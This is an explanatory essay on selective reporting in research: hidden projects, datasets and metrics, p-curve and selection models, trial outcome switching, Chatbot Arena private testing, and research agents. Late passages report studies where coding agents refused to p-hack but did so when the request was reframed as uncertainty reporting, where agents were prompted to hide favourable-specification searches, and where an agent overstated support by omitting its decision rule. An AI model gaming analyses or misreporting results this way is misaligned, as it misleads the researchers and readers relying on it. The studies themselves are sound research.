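p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / rank

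where the smallest p-value has rank 1. With m = 28, only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant.

That calculation counts only the tests that led to a paper, and Suchak and colleagues did not think it possible to identify the true number. Their published p-values allow a rough check. The link between depression and inflammatory bowel disease ranks 13th, with a p-value of 0.002, which adjusts to 0.017 for 28 tests. The 341 papers used 169 predictors between them. If researchers had tried all 169 on depression and the unpublished tests were all non-significant, the adjusted value would be 0.15 and the link would no longer be significant, leaving 12 associations that are. With 700 tests, 11 would remain. The hidden tests matter a great deal for the weaker associations but very little for the strongest, though even those may not be causal.

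One of the 28 papers linked depression to vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.032. A full multiverse analysis could vary the survey years, the control variables and the definition of depression, and might well show that the result is fragile. But it would cover only vitamin D and depression, so it would not reveal the other predictors that someone tried and dropped. Placing all 28 curves side by side would not reveal them either.

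This can happen without anyone hiding anything. If 169 separate teams each tested one predictor and only those with significant results wrote papers, the literature would look the same as if one operator had run all 169 tests. Suchak and colleagues make the related point that one group testing 28 predictors and correcting for multiple tests could reach completely different results from 28 groups testing one each.

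The pattern extends beyond one survey. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health datasets and found signs that papers using nine of them were being mass-produced. In 2025, 23,005 papers mentioned those nine datasets, 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. Growth alone does not show that a paper is bad, but some publishers no longer judge every paper individually. PLOS and Frontiers will no longer consider studies based solely on NHANES, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026).

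### What outsiders can infer without a list

Selective publication can leave traces in the pattern of results across many studies. Statistical methods cannot detect these traces from a single study, because it supplies only one point in that pattern.

The oldest method is the funnel plot, which plots each study's estimate against its precision. If researchers publish everything, the points form a funnel, with small studies scattered widely on both sides of the average and large ones close to it. If they withhold insignificant results, the small studies they publish will mostly have large estimates, and one side of the funnel will be sparse. A common test regresses each study's z-statistic (its estimate divided by its standard error) on one over the standard error, and treats a non-zero intercept as a sign of selection. Andrews and Kasy show that this test is valid if true effects are unrelated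 to study size, although it misses some forms of selection. The assumption fails if, for example, researchers run small studies where they expect large effects. Franco and colleagues add that the studies must have comparable outcomes, so a funnel plot can't be used for an operator's 20 unrelated projects.

*P-Curve*, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons published before they developed the specification curve, describes a method that can combine results from unrelated topics. The method uses only significant p-values because researchers may hide the rest. If no effect exists, a significant p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05. Real effects produce more values near 0. Researchers who p-hack only until they reach significance produce more values near 0.05.

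To test for real effects, an analyst divides each p-value by 0.05, sums the logarithms of the results and multiplies the sum by −2. If no effect exists, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution. In an example from Simonsohn and colleagues, three studies have p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04. The statistic is 14.71 on six degrees of freedom (p = 0.022), so selective reporting is unlikely to explain all three results.

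Simonsohn and colleagues also describe a simpler version that counts how many p-values fall below 0.025. In the depression papers, 19 of the 28 do. If none of the associations existed, 19 or more would do so by chance about 4% of the time. Like the correction above, this suggests that selection does not explain all of the associations. It is only a rough check, because p-curve requires independent p-values and these come from overlapping participants in one survey. It also does not rule out confounding, because flawed studies can produce the same pattern as real effects, as Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge.

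P-curve tests whether selection alone could explain a set of results. It does not measure the file drawer, and Replication Index's *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026) points out that it does not even test whether publication bias exists. P-curve can work well for a simple file drawer. If an operator studies nonexistent effects and publishes every project with p < 0.05, the p-curve will be flat, as it should be.

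An operator that publishes only its best project can defeat the method. Suppose it runs 100 null projects and publishes the one with the smallest p-value. That p-value is below 0.01 in 63% of batches and between 0.04 and 0.05 in only about 1%, a ratio of 58 to one. For studies with a 79% chance of detecting a real effect, Simonsohn and colleagues give a ratio of about 18 to one. The published null projects would therefore look more convincing than those studies of real effects.

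Simonsohn and colleagues assumed that people who p-hack usually stop once they reach significance. That is plausible when each extra attempt takes a person's time, but much less so for agents that can run a whole batch with little effort. Ulrich and Miller raised a version of this problem before agents did such work, objecting that the original p-curve tests miss researchers who run many tests and report only the smallest p-value. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) cite this objection in *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* and argue that the tests lack the properties claimed for them.

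Z-curve is also meant to estimate the size of the file drawer. It converts significant p-values to z-scores, fits a mixture of studies with different levels of power, and extrapolates to the number of non-significant studies expected alongside them. If the average study had a 20% chance of producing a significant result, 100 significant results would imply about 400 non-significant ones. Replication Index's *z curve an even better p curve* (2021) argues that the method provides everything p-curve does and also measures selection. The site belongs to Ulrich Schimmack, one of z-curve's developers. The extrapolation is least certain for studies with little power, because few of them produce significant results. The method also assumes that a significant result's chance of being published doesn't depend on how small its p-value is, so choosing the best of 100 results would distort this estimate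 too.

Selection models estimate the publication probability p(x) directly. The first of Andrews and Kasy's two methods for doing this uses replications. Suppose another team repeats every published study with the same sample size. Without selection, the original and the repeat are interchangeable, so an original z-statistic of 2.5 followed by 1.0 should be as common as 1.0 followed by 2.5. If the first order is ten times as common, a result of 2.5 was ten times as likely to be published as a result of 1.0. The method would still work if an operator published only its best project, because the operator did not select the replication data.

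The second way compares published studies with different standard errors, so it needs no replications. Like the funnel plot, it assumes that true effects are unrelated to precision, and it also assumes that publication depends only on the z-statistic.

Andrews and Kasy used data from large replication projects in economics and psychology to estimate that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In studies of minimum wages and employment, they estimated that significant negative effects were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant results. They found no clear selection in studies of deworming and children's weight. In the TESS data, where the full list of studies is known, strong results were about three times as likely to be published as null ones. The replication figure may be so much higher partly because Andrews and Kasy's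 model also treats unreported analyses as unpublished studies. The model cannot separate a dropped project from a dropped specification.

It also cannot estimate how many projects were dropped, because it recovers only relative probabilities of publication. An operator that publishes every significant result and one in 30 of the rest produces the same distribution of published results as one that publishes 1% of its significant results and one in 3,000 of the rest. The relative probabilities are enough to correct the estimates, but the number of dropped projects could differ a hundredfold for the same number of publications.

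### If every paper reported a whole curve

These methods expect one p-value, or one estimate with its standard error, from each independent study. A multiverse of 24 specifications supplies 24 of each, all from largely the same data. Entering them as separate studies can make weak evidence look strong. A single p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence in a p-curve test, since a fifth of significant results fall that low when there is no effect. But if all 24 specifications in one project had a p-value of 0.01, the test would treat them as 24 independent results and return a p-value of about 0.005. Funnel plots have the same problem. If 80% of the variance is shared, treating the 24 estimates as independent makes the standard error of their average more than four times too small.

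The natural fix is to take one summary from each report, such as the p-value from the joint test. Researchers could then apply p-curve to whole curves, and its results would be easier to interpret. If every multiverse is complete, nobody can have p-hacked among the specifications, so a flat p-curve would suggest that researchers had dropped failed projects and that the published effects were not real. But researchers would have to agree on the summary in advance, because an operator free to choose one could again report selectively. In the job-application experiment, for example, the main joint test gave a far smaller p-value than the count of signs did.

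With whole curves, an operator could also keep projects whose estimates are all positive, whether or not the joint test gives p < 0.05. Published results would then show no sudden jump at the significance threshold, the sign that some tests for publication bias look for. The second approach of Andrews and Kasy would also be unreliable, because publication would depend on more than the z-statistic. A more general version of their replication approach allows publication to depend on robustness checks missing from the data. It can still correct the published estimates, but only if someone replicates the studies.

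Even with a suitable summary, the analyst needs enough reports that went through similar selection. The 288 finance papers came from one pipeline, so a reader who knew this could study them together. If the operator had released them under different names, readers would not know which papers to group, and if it had published only one, they would have no pattern to examine.

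## What happens when datasets and metrics are dropped?

An operator can hide a failed attempt without abandoning the whole project by keeping the question and changing the dataset or metric. The tutoring team could analyze records from five districts and report only the district where tutoring looks best. It could also stay with one district, score the same pupils on the state test, course grades, a classroom quiz and teachers' ratings, and build its multiverse around whichever metric shows the largest gain. Either way, the team can still publish all 24 specifications for the dataset and metric it chose.

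Machine-learning researchers face the same choices when they pick test datasets and error metrics, and so does a research agent that evaluates its own method. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that the choice of datasets can significantly distort how good a forecasting model looks, even as the number of reported datasets grows. The paper also counts a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking, since researchers often limit their datasets for ordinary reasons such as limited computing power. As with dropped projects, though, choosing datasets creates a bias in the operator's favour only when the choice depends on the results.

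### Five datasets and four metrics

Suppose tutoring has no effect and the team tries all 5 × 4 = 20 combinations of district and metric. For each, it runs a complete multiverse analysis and a joint test with a 5% false positive rate. If the 20 tests were independent, at least one would give a false positive 64% of the time, just as with 20 unrelated projects. But the four metrics in a district describe the same pupils, so a lucky year for the tutored pupils would probably raise their test scores, grades and ratings together.

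A variant of the earlier model of shared luck shows how much this matters. Let the result for district d and metric m be

z_dm = √ρ × a_d + √(1 − ρ) × b_dm

where a_d is luck that all the metrics in a district share, b_dm is luck specific to one metric, and ρ is the correlation between the results on any two metrics. Both kinds of luck are standard normal, and a combination passes if z exceeds 1.645. Once a_d is fixed, the four metrics pass or fail independently, so the chance that all four fail in one district is the average over a_d of

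Φ((1.645 − √ρ × a_d) / √(1 − ρ))⁴

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The districts have different pupils, so raising this average to the fifth power gives the chance that all 20 combinations fail. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a formula of the same kind for hidden versions of AI models.

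| Correlation between metrics | Chance that at least one of 4 metrics passes in one district | Chance that at least one of 20 combinations passes | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 64% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 54% | 15 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 43% | 11 |
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 5 |

If the four metrics in one district have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, they count as only about two independent attempts, while a single metric in five districts counts as five. Hiding a dataset therefore usually does more damage than hiding a metric, because each new group of pupils gives another independent chance of a lucky result.

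The correlation that matters is the one between chance errors in the final scores, and it can be hard to judge even with all the results. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small language model and gave them two tests. The versions' answers to individual questions had a correlation of about 0.9, but their combined scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The combined score gave both tests equal weight, and the shorter test, with 1,319 maths problems, accounted for 91% of the chance variation. The correlation between combined scores rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the longer test, rather than single questions, as the units that varied by chance.

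Choosing which dataset to publish can also mislead readers even when the result isn't due to chance. If tutoring truly raises scores by 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 points in the five districts, the average gain is 2. An operator that publishes only the result from the last district reports a true effect, but readers who apply it elsewhere will expect far too large a gain. A larger sample from that district would only make the estimate of 7 more precise, and a second team that repeated the study there would confirm it.

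### One protocol in many samples

Researchers usually don't know what the same multiverse would have looked like in another sample. In *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) checked this using 10 preregistered replication projects in psychology, in which many laboratories followed the same protocol with different participants. The projects covered 211 samples and 14 outcomes, for a total of 294 studies when each laboratory is counted once for each outcome it measured.

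For each study, Olsson-Collentine and colleagues built a multiverse from different rules for excluding participants and different ways of combining questionnaire items. They did not change the statistical model or swap one outcome for another. The multiverses contained between about 3,800 and 1.5 million possible specifications. Even so, only 89 of the 294 studies (30%) had any specification with a significant effect in the hypothesised direction, and 46% had no significant effect in either direction. Most of the projects had found no effect overall, so Olsson-Collentine and colleagues suggest that turning a null result into a significant one may be harder than many researchers expect.

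An operator that must publish a complete multiverse can't pick its favourite specification, but it could easily make up for this by trying more datasets. If we leave out the two projects that seem to have studied a real effect, 75 of the remaining 240 studies (31%) contained at least one significant result in the hypothesised direction. When no effect exists, a single test has a 2.5% chance of producing such a result, so 15 independent tests would produce at least one about 32% of the time. By this rough measure, thousands of specifications on one dataset give a p-hacker about the same chance of a significant result as a single fixed analysis on each of 15 datasets. The share of studies varied from 0% to 62% between outcomes, so 15 is only an average.

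In one of the projects, 24 laboratories tested "ego depletion", the idea that a mentally demanding task makes people perform worse on the next one. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues plot 16 of them. In the median laboratory, fewer than 1% of specifications were significant. In Laboratory 4, 24% were significant in the hypothesised direction. Two other laboratories had similarly high shares, but in the opposite direction. An operator who held all these datasets could publish only the complete multiverse from Laboratory 4, and readers would see thousands of specifications, about a quarter of them supporting the theory.

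The choices that mattered also differed between laboratories. In Laboratory 7, the estimate depended most on how accurate participants had to be to stay in the analysis, and in Laboratory 6 on the rule for removing outliers. No two of the 16 laboratories had the same pattern, although all used the same design. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues conclude that the results of one multiverse will not necessarily replicate in new data, and think that many analysts underappreciate this.

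The tutoring team's finding might therefore depend on household income only in the team's own district. An operator with several districts could look for one where controlling for income happens to make no difference. The curve for that district would be complete, and the finding would look robust to controlling for income, even though that choice undermines it in other districts.

Sample size had almost no relationship with how much the estimates varied within a study, but combining laboratories reduced the variation. Within a typical study, the standard deviation of estimates across specifications was about 0.11, in units of the standardised effect. When Olsson-Collentine and colleagues picked one specification at random from each laboratory and averaged the results across a project, the averages varied by at most 0.04. A reader who can see every dataset therefore gets a much steadier answer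 than a reader who sees only one.

### When trials change their outcomes

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues warn that p-hacking may be easier when the options are less correlated, for example when researchers can switch to a different outcome. They cite surveys in which 50% to 60% of psychologists admitted to not reporting all the outcomes they measured in a study. Clinical trials offer better evidence than surveys, because researchers must usually register their outcomes before a trial starts. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the registered ones, or changing which outcome counts as the main one.

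For the *COMPare* project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if no earlier protocol was public, with its registry entry. Each check took one to seven hours.

| | Planned before the trial | Reported as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 74 (76%) |
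| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 450 (55%) |

Thirteen of the 67 trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether. The articles also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct reporting, because researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. That figure is high partly because a single undeclared secondary outcome counted as a discrepancy. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

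COMPare did not measure whether the changes favoured significant results. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined this and found that switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, describes a similar pattern in a 2024 study of stroke trials, where negative findings were associated with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones.

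Newer audits suggest that the problem persists. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in the primary outcome of 76 of 285 gastroenterology and hepatology trials (27%). In 32 of them, the researchers had changed when they measured the outcome, which can make a result look more favorable, just as changing the measure can. In 21, they had omitted a registered primary outcome. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that the primary outcomes in 27% of 466 articles did not match the registered ones at all. Only four articles gave specific reasons for a mismatch.

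As with the antidepressant trials, a complete multiverse would reveal a switched outcome only if it included the registered one. For instance, a trial could register pain after six weeks as its outcome, yet every specification in the multiverse could use pain after 12 weeks.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

AI companies can also choose among many results before making any public. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings.

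*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Companies could see how their variants scored and did not have to release them all. The hidden attempts are model versions rather than datasets or metrics, but a company that publishes the best of 27 scores benefits from luck in the same way. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

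If the variants are equally good, luck inflates the best score, as it does with the best of many backtests. With N variants, the expected inflation is σ times the average value of the largest of N standard normal draws. Here σ is the standard deviation of the chance error in one variant's score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses this formula and estimates the inflation by resampling 4,676 Arena votes. Published estimates differ mainly because they imply very different values of σ. The last column shows these values, calculated from the formula.

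| Estimate | Variants | Inflation in points | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, simulation | 20 | About 50 | 27 |
| *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three evaluation set-ups | 27 | 32, 45 and 56 | 16 to 28 |
| Arena's own analysis, after 3,000 votes | 50 | About 11 | 5 |

A summary box in *The Leaderboard Illusion* still puts the inflation at about 100 points for only 10 variants, which is inconsistent with the 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected to the 100-point claim, replying that the simulation used an arbitrary variance unrelated to real scores and that the true inflation is small and shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The objection to the variance is fair, since σ determines the estimated inflation. But the estimate of 11 points assumes that each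 score is already based on many votes.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test. They submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was noise. But a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a σ of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then gain about 20 points from noise alone.

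Even a small gain can change a model's rank. On a different leaderboard, Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked model from another provider. They found no statistical support for 391 of them, even without accounting for any hidden variants.

Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best models, which benefits users. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real and will remain after new votes. But new votes correct only for luck, not for a variant that suits Arena's voters better than it suits anyone else. The software blogger Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said it would also add the publicly released version.

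The rules later changed, though less than Singh and colleagues wanted. The September 2025 policy of LMArena (now Arena) explicitly allows every company to test several variants before release. A score based on votes from before a model's release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also now keeps public lists of retired models and of changes to its methods. It kept the rules on private testing in its April 2026 policy.

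The preliminary label warns readers about inflation, which may take a while to disappear. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point gain after 3,000 private votes would fall to about 7 points after another 2,000, and to 1 point after another 30,000. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time, but the current policy does neither.

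### Putting every dataset and metric into the multiverse

The tutoring team could avoid these problems by reporting all 20 combinations, for a total of 480 specifications. Readers would then see how many of the five districts and four metrics show the gain, as well as the true differences between districts that a single curve hides.

When every combination is on record, the team can also run the corrected joint test, which is impossible when projects are hidden. The test compares the team's best result with the best result from each round of shuffling. Each pupil's metrics stay together in the shuffle, so the test accounts for the correlation between them without anyone having to estimate it. At a correlation of 0.8, this brings the false positive rate from 43% back down to 5%. The team would still have to present the metrics separately, because they are used to answer different questions.

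All of this works only for the datasets and metrics that the team declares. An operator could try 10 districts, again with no true effect, and publish the best five as if it had tried no others. The five best of 10 standard normal results have an expected mean of 0.74. Pooling five districts means adding their z-values and dividing by √5, which here gives an expected value of 1.65, almost exactly the significance threshold. The pooled test therefore passes about half the time, although its stated error rate is 5%. If the operator had published only the best district, it would have passed 40% of the time.

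The larger report would also look more trustworthy. In 62% of cases, all five published districts would show a gain, which most readers would find more convincing than a gain in one. Requiring more datasets does not prevent selective reporting, since an operator can always try more than it declares. Asking how many it tried does not prevent it either. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they tested, but note that a declared count alone does not verify how a company settled on its set of candidates.

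A fuller list exists for Chatbot Arena, at least, because Arena runs the private tests on its own platform and knows which variants each company submitted there and how they scored. Under its current policy, it shares each company's results only with that company.

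## How much selection by research agents would a complete multiverse catch?

Hidden projects, datasets and metrics would be a minor problem if research agents did nearly all their selecting among specifications, where a complete multiverse would expose it. There is good evidence that analysis choices matter a great deal. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently test it on the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study, within a set tolerance.

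### Same data, opposite conclusions

Research agents disagree in much the same way, and a short prompt can influence which side they take. Miao and colleagues gave each agent a dataset and one of four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, or how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each agent also had a persona, a paragraph stating a belief about the answer. For each question, 20 agents had one belief and 20 had the opposing one. No persona told an agent to p-hack or reach a particular result.

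Each agent worked through 10 rounds. In each round, it fitted 10 specifications, looked at the results and decided what to try next. At the end, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its finding.

On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey. The estimates of teams with anti-immigration and pro-immigration views differed by 0.028 on average, which is a disagreement of 2.8 percentage points about how a one-point rise in the immigrant share changes support for welfare. The gap between the opposing agents was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with welfare attitudes, the agents still differed by 0.008.

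The sign of an agent's estimate depended heavily on how the agent measured immigration. Using stocks (the share of residents born abroad) multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, after adjusting for the other choices, while using flows (the rate at which migrants arrive) multiplied them by 5.3. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had about twice the odds of using flows. Agents using stocks were answering a different question from agents using flows, but that does not explain all of the disagreement, because a gap also appeared when Miao and colleagues fixed both the immigration measure and the outcome in advance.

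Reviewers could not have corrected this by rejecting bad analyses. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 analyses, and 31 were passed by most of the experts assigned to them.

Because the agents logged everything, Miao and colleagues could also see when the results of agents with opposing personas diverged. In the first round, the two groups' average results were nearly identical. The averages moved apart as the agents explored different specifications, and the gap widened again when each agent chose which specification to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

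A complete multiverse would expose the final choice of specification, because readers would see the other 99. Selection during exploration is harder to deal with. An agent that had mostly tried flow measures could publish all 100 of its specifications and still give readers a slanted curve. The curve would be incomplete, because it left out reasonable analyses of stocks, but readers might not notice. Miao and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling specifications from pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents. Of the 4,392 that passed review, 71% gave a negative estimate.

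The experiment does not show how often agents search for a preferred result on their own initiative, because its instructions required 100 specifications and a single headline finding, and repeated the agent's perspective before every round.

### Beliefs, instructions and refusals

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested beliefs and instructions separately. They ran 4,946 agent analyses of three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. They also fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate.

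Each agent received one of five prompts. One was neutral, one called for scepticism about the hypothesis and one for confidence in it. The other two told the agent to search exhaustively for the most favourable defensible specification, and the stronger of these also told it not to mention this in its report. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the stronger search prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the question. The difference between the sceptical and confident prompts was modest, which suggests that telling an agent to search affects its results far more than telling it what to believe.

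A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run. It excluded 21% to 23% of runs under the first three prompts, compared with 53% and 57% under the two that asked for a search. Removing these runs narrowed the differences in support but did not eliminate them. The auditor had an advantage over ordinary readers, who see only the report.

Agents sometimes refuse to search for a significant result. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a study of this, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher et al., 2026). Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect, and varied how they framed the research and how hard they pressed for significance. Both agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when a prompt described the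 same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents searched systematically through specifications and their estimates became inflated, more so for studies whose design left more choices open.

The wording that got past the refusals is close to an honest request for a multiverse analysis. The two differ in what happens to the results afterwards, so requiring the report to include every specification would deal with this problem better than refusing the request.

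Another experiment found less bias in the estimates themselves. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the question of immigration and welfare. A prompt with an anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. With a different prompt, the researchers asked both agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mainly because it left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant.

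Miao and colleagues found that beliefs alone changed the estimates on almost the same question, which is in tension with the result from Alizadeh and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, and Alizadeh and colleagues let agents decide how many specifications to run. The repeated reminders and the single headline finding may explain part of the difference, but neither experiment tested this.

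Balani and Panda also found that instructions can distort an agent's reading of results. They gave a language model fixed summaries of studies and told it how to approach them. When they asked for brutal criticism of a study of a real effect, the model misjudged the evidence in 29 of 30 responses. When they asked it to look for significance in a study too small to be conclusive, it misjudged the evidence in all 30, mostly by treating the study as good evidence of no effect. Another language model scored the responses, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

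A complete multiverse protects well against misreadings of this kind. An agent can still draw the wrong conclusion, but readers have all the estimates and can apply their own rule to them.

### What a multiverse finds in published papers

These experiments created the pressure they studied. *When AI Analysts Disagree* instead examined 10 papers that human researchers had published in a leading management journal. One agent listed the alternative analysis choices for each paper, and another threw out the invalid ones and chose how to calculate significance before anyone saw an estimate. The agents then ran 1,755 specifications. A conclusion survived a specification if the estimate had the same sign as the published estimate and p < 0.05.

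In six of the 10 papers, the conclusion survived in fewer than a fifth of the specifications, and in two of those it survived in none. The direction of the effect usually held up better than its significance. The 10 papers were not a random sample. A low survival rate can also result from too little data, and the rate depends on which alternatives are included. A model from another company repeated all 10 assessments and reached the same overall verdict on six. For one paper, it found that the conclusion survived in 46% of specifications rather than 10%, because it never proposed a control for diverging trends that the first assessment had included in every specification.

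Some of the papers contained patterns that selective reporting would produce. In one, only the published version of the sample, out of several variants, reached p < 0.05. Another left out a test that had appeared in an earlier public version, and the agents found no significant effect when they reran it. Five papers made a claim about robustness that their own data did not support. One reported that clustering standard errors at the level of treatment assignment made no difference, but every headline specification lost significance when the agents clustered them that way.

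None of this proves that the researchers meant to mislead. They may have had good reasons they did not write down, a referee may have asked for the change, or the journal may have been short of space. Researchers who let the data guide their analysis choices in good faith (the "garden of forking paths") could leave the same pattern. *When AI Analysts Disagree* recommends letting researchers inspect an assessment and respond before anyone publicly identifies their paper.

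One of the 10 papers also has a problem that a multiverse alone would not have revealed. Its conclusion survived in 91 of 192 specifications, which looks fairly good, but in 90 of those the supposed effect also appeared before the treatment. Nearly all the favourable specifications therefore shared a bias, much as the specifications in a lucky project share the same chance error.

### A lucky project can have a typical result

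Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for judging whether someone has picked an unusual specification. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and allows for chance in the data, whereas the m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. For a reported result t₀ from dataset D, it is

m = 2 × min{Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀]}

where A is an analysis drawn at random from a stated set of reasonable ones, and T(D, A) is the result it gives. A result in the middle of the set has an m-value of 1. The highest of 100 results has an m-value of 0.02, because only one result in 100 is at least that high and the formula doubles this share.

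To estimate m-values, Miao and colleagues pooled the specifications of many agents into a reference set, which cost about $100 for the immigration question. They then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that the human teams had reported. If the teams had drawn these at random from the reference set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider these figures consistent with substantial selective reporting. It is also possible that some of the human results look extreme only because the reference set is too narrow, since about a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried.

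The m-value can reveal a search among specifications but not a search among projects, because D is the same on both sides of the comparison. In the earlier model of shared and specific chance error, suppose there is no true effect and 80% of the variance is shared.

| | Best specification in one project | Middle specification in the luckiest of 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error of the project | 0.6 | 1.67 |
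| Reported result | About 1.72 | 1.67 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| m-value | 0.02 | 1 |

Both results are false positives with nearly the same p-value. The m-value flags the one in the first column, which an agent found by trying 100 specifications. The one in the second column looks entirely typical because the operator's choice of project raised the whole curve. Miao and colleagues sort claims by both values, using labels such as "robust signal" and "analysis-fragile", and the second result would presumably count as a robust signal.

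They suggest extending the method to cover the choice of dataset, benchmark or metric. This would help if the 20 projects tested the same claim on different datasets and the reference set included all 20 datasets. The m-value of the luckiest project's middle result would then fall from 1 to about 0.08. But this calculation, like the corrected joint test, requires the 19 hidden datasets. If the projects were about unrelated questions, there would be no natural reference set.

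### The price of a false positive

Requiring a complete multiverse still increases the number of projects an operator needs to get a false positive, even if it can hide projects. In the same model, an agent that tries 100 specifications on a nonexistent effect and reports the best one gets a significant result about 28% of the time, so the operator needs three or four projects on average for each false positive. If it has to publish the complete curve with a valid 5% joint test, it needs 20, nearly six times as many. If only half the variance is shared, so that results differ more between specifications, the best of 100 is significant about 56% of the time, and disclosure increases the number of projects needed about elevenfold.

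*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated researchers studying an effect that did not exist. The researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after looking at the results, control for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Those who used all four options found a significant result about 61% of the time. An operator with 18 hidden projects and a valid 5% test in each has nearly the same chance of at least one false positive, 60% by the usual formula (1 − 0.95^18).

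An operator would probably need fewer than eighteen to make up for a disclosure rule, because a multiverse would not necessarily remove all four freedoms. A team could leave the second outcome measure out of its multiverse, which would make it a hidden metric. Adding participants after a first look at the data is a form of peeking, and a curve for the final sample would not show it.

The cost of those 18 projects depends on what each one involves.

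| Type of hidden project | Cost of one | Cost of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fits 100 specifications to a prepared dataset (Miao and colleagues) | $1.68 | $30 |
| Agents carry out a multiverse assessment of a published paper (*When AI Analysts Disagree*) | $56 | $1,008 |
| Agents run a study with human participants, excluding recruitment (*Closing the empirical loop*) | $114 | $2,052 |
| Agents train and test an AI model (hypothetical cost) | $10,000 | $180,000 |

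The $30 figure is a lower limit because it excludes the cost of finding a question, cleaning the data and checking that the set of specifications is complete. About $1,000 is more realistic for a careful multiverse on existing data. That is little money for a company or a university department, so cost alone would not stop an operator from selecting among questions, datasets, metrics or projects before running the multiverse. Cost could be an obstacle in fields where each attempt requires a long training run or a laboratory experiment.

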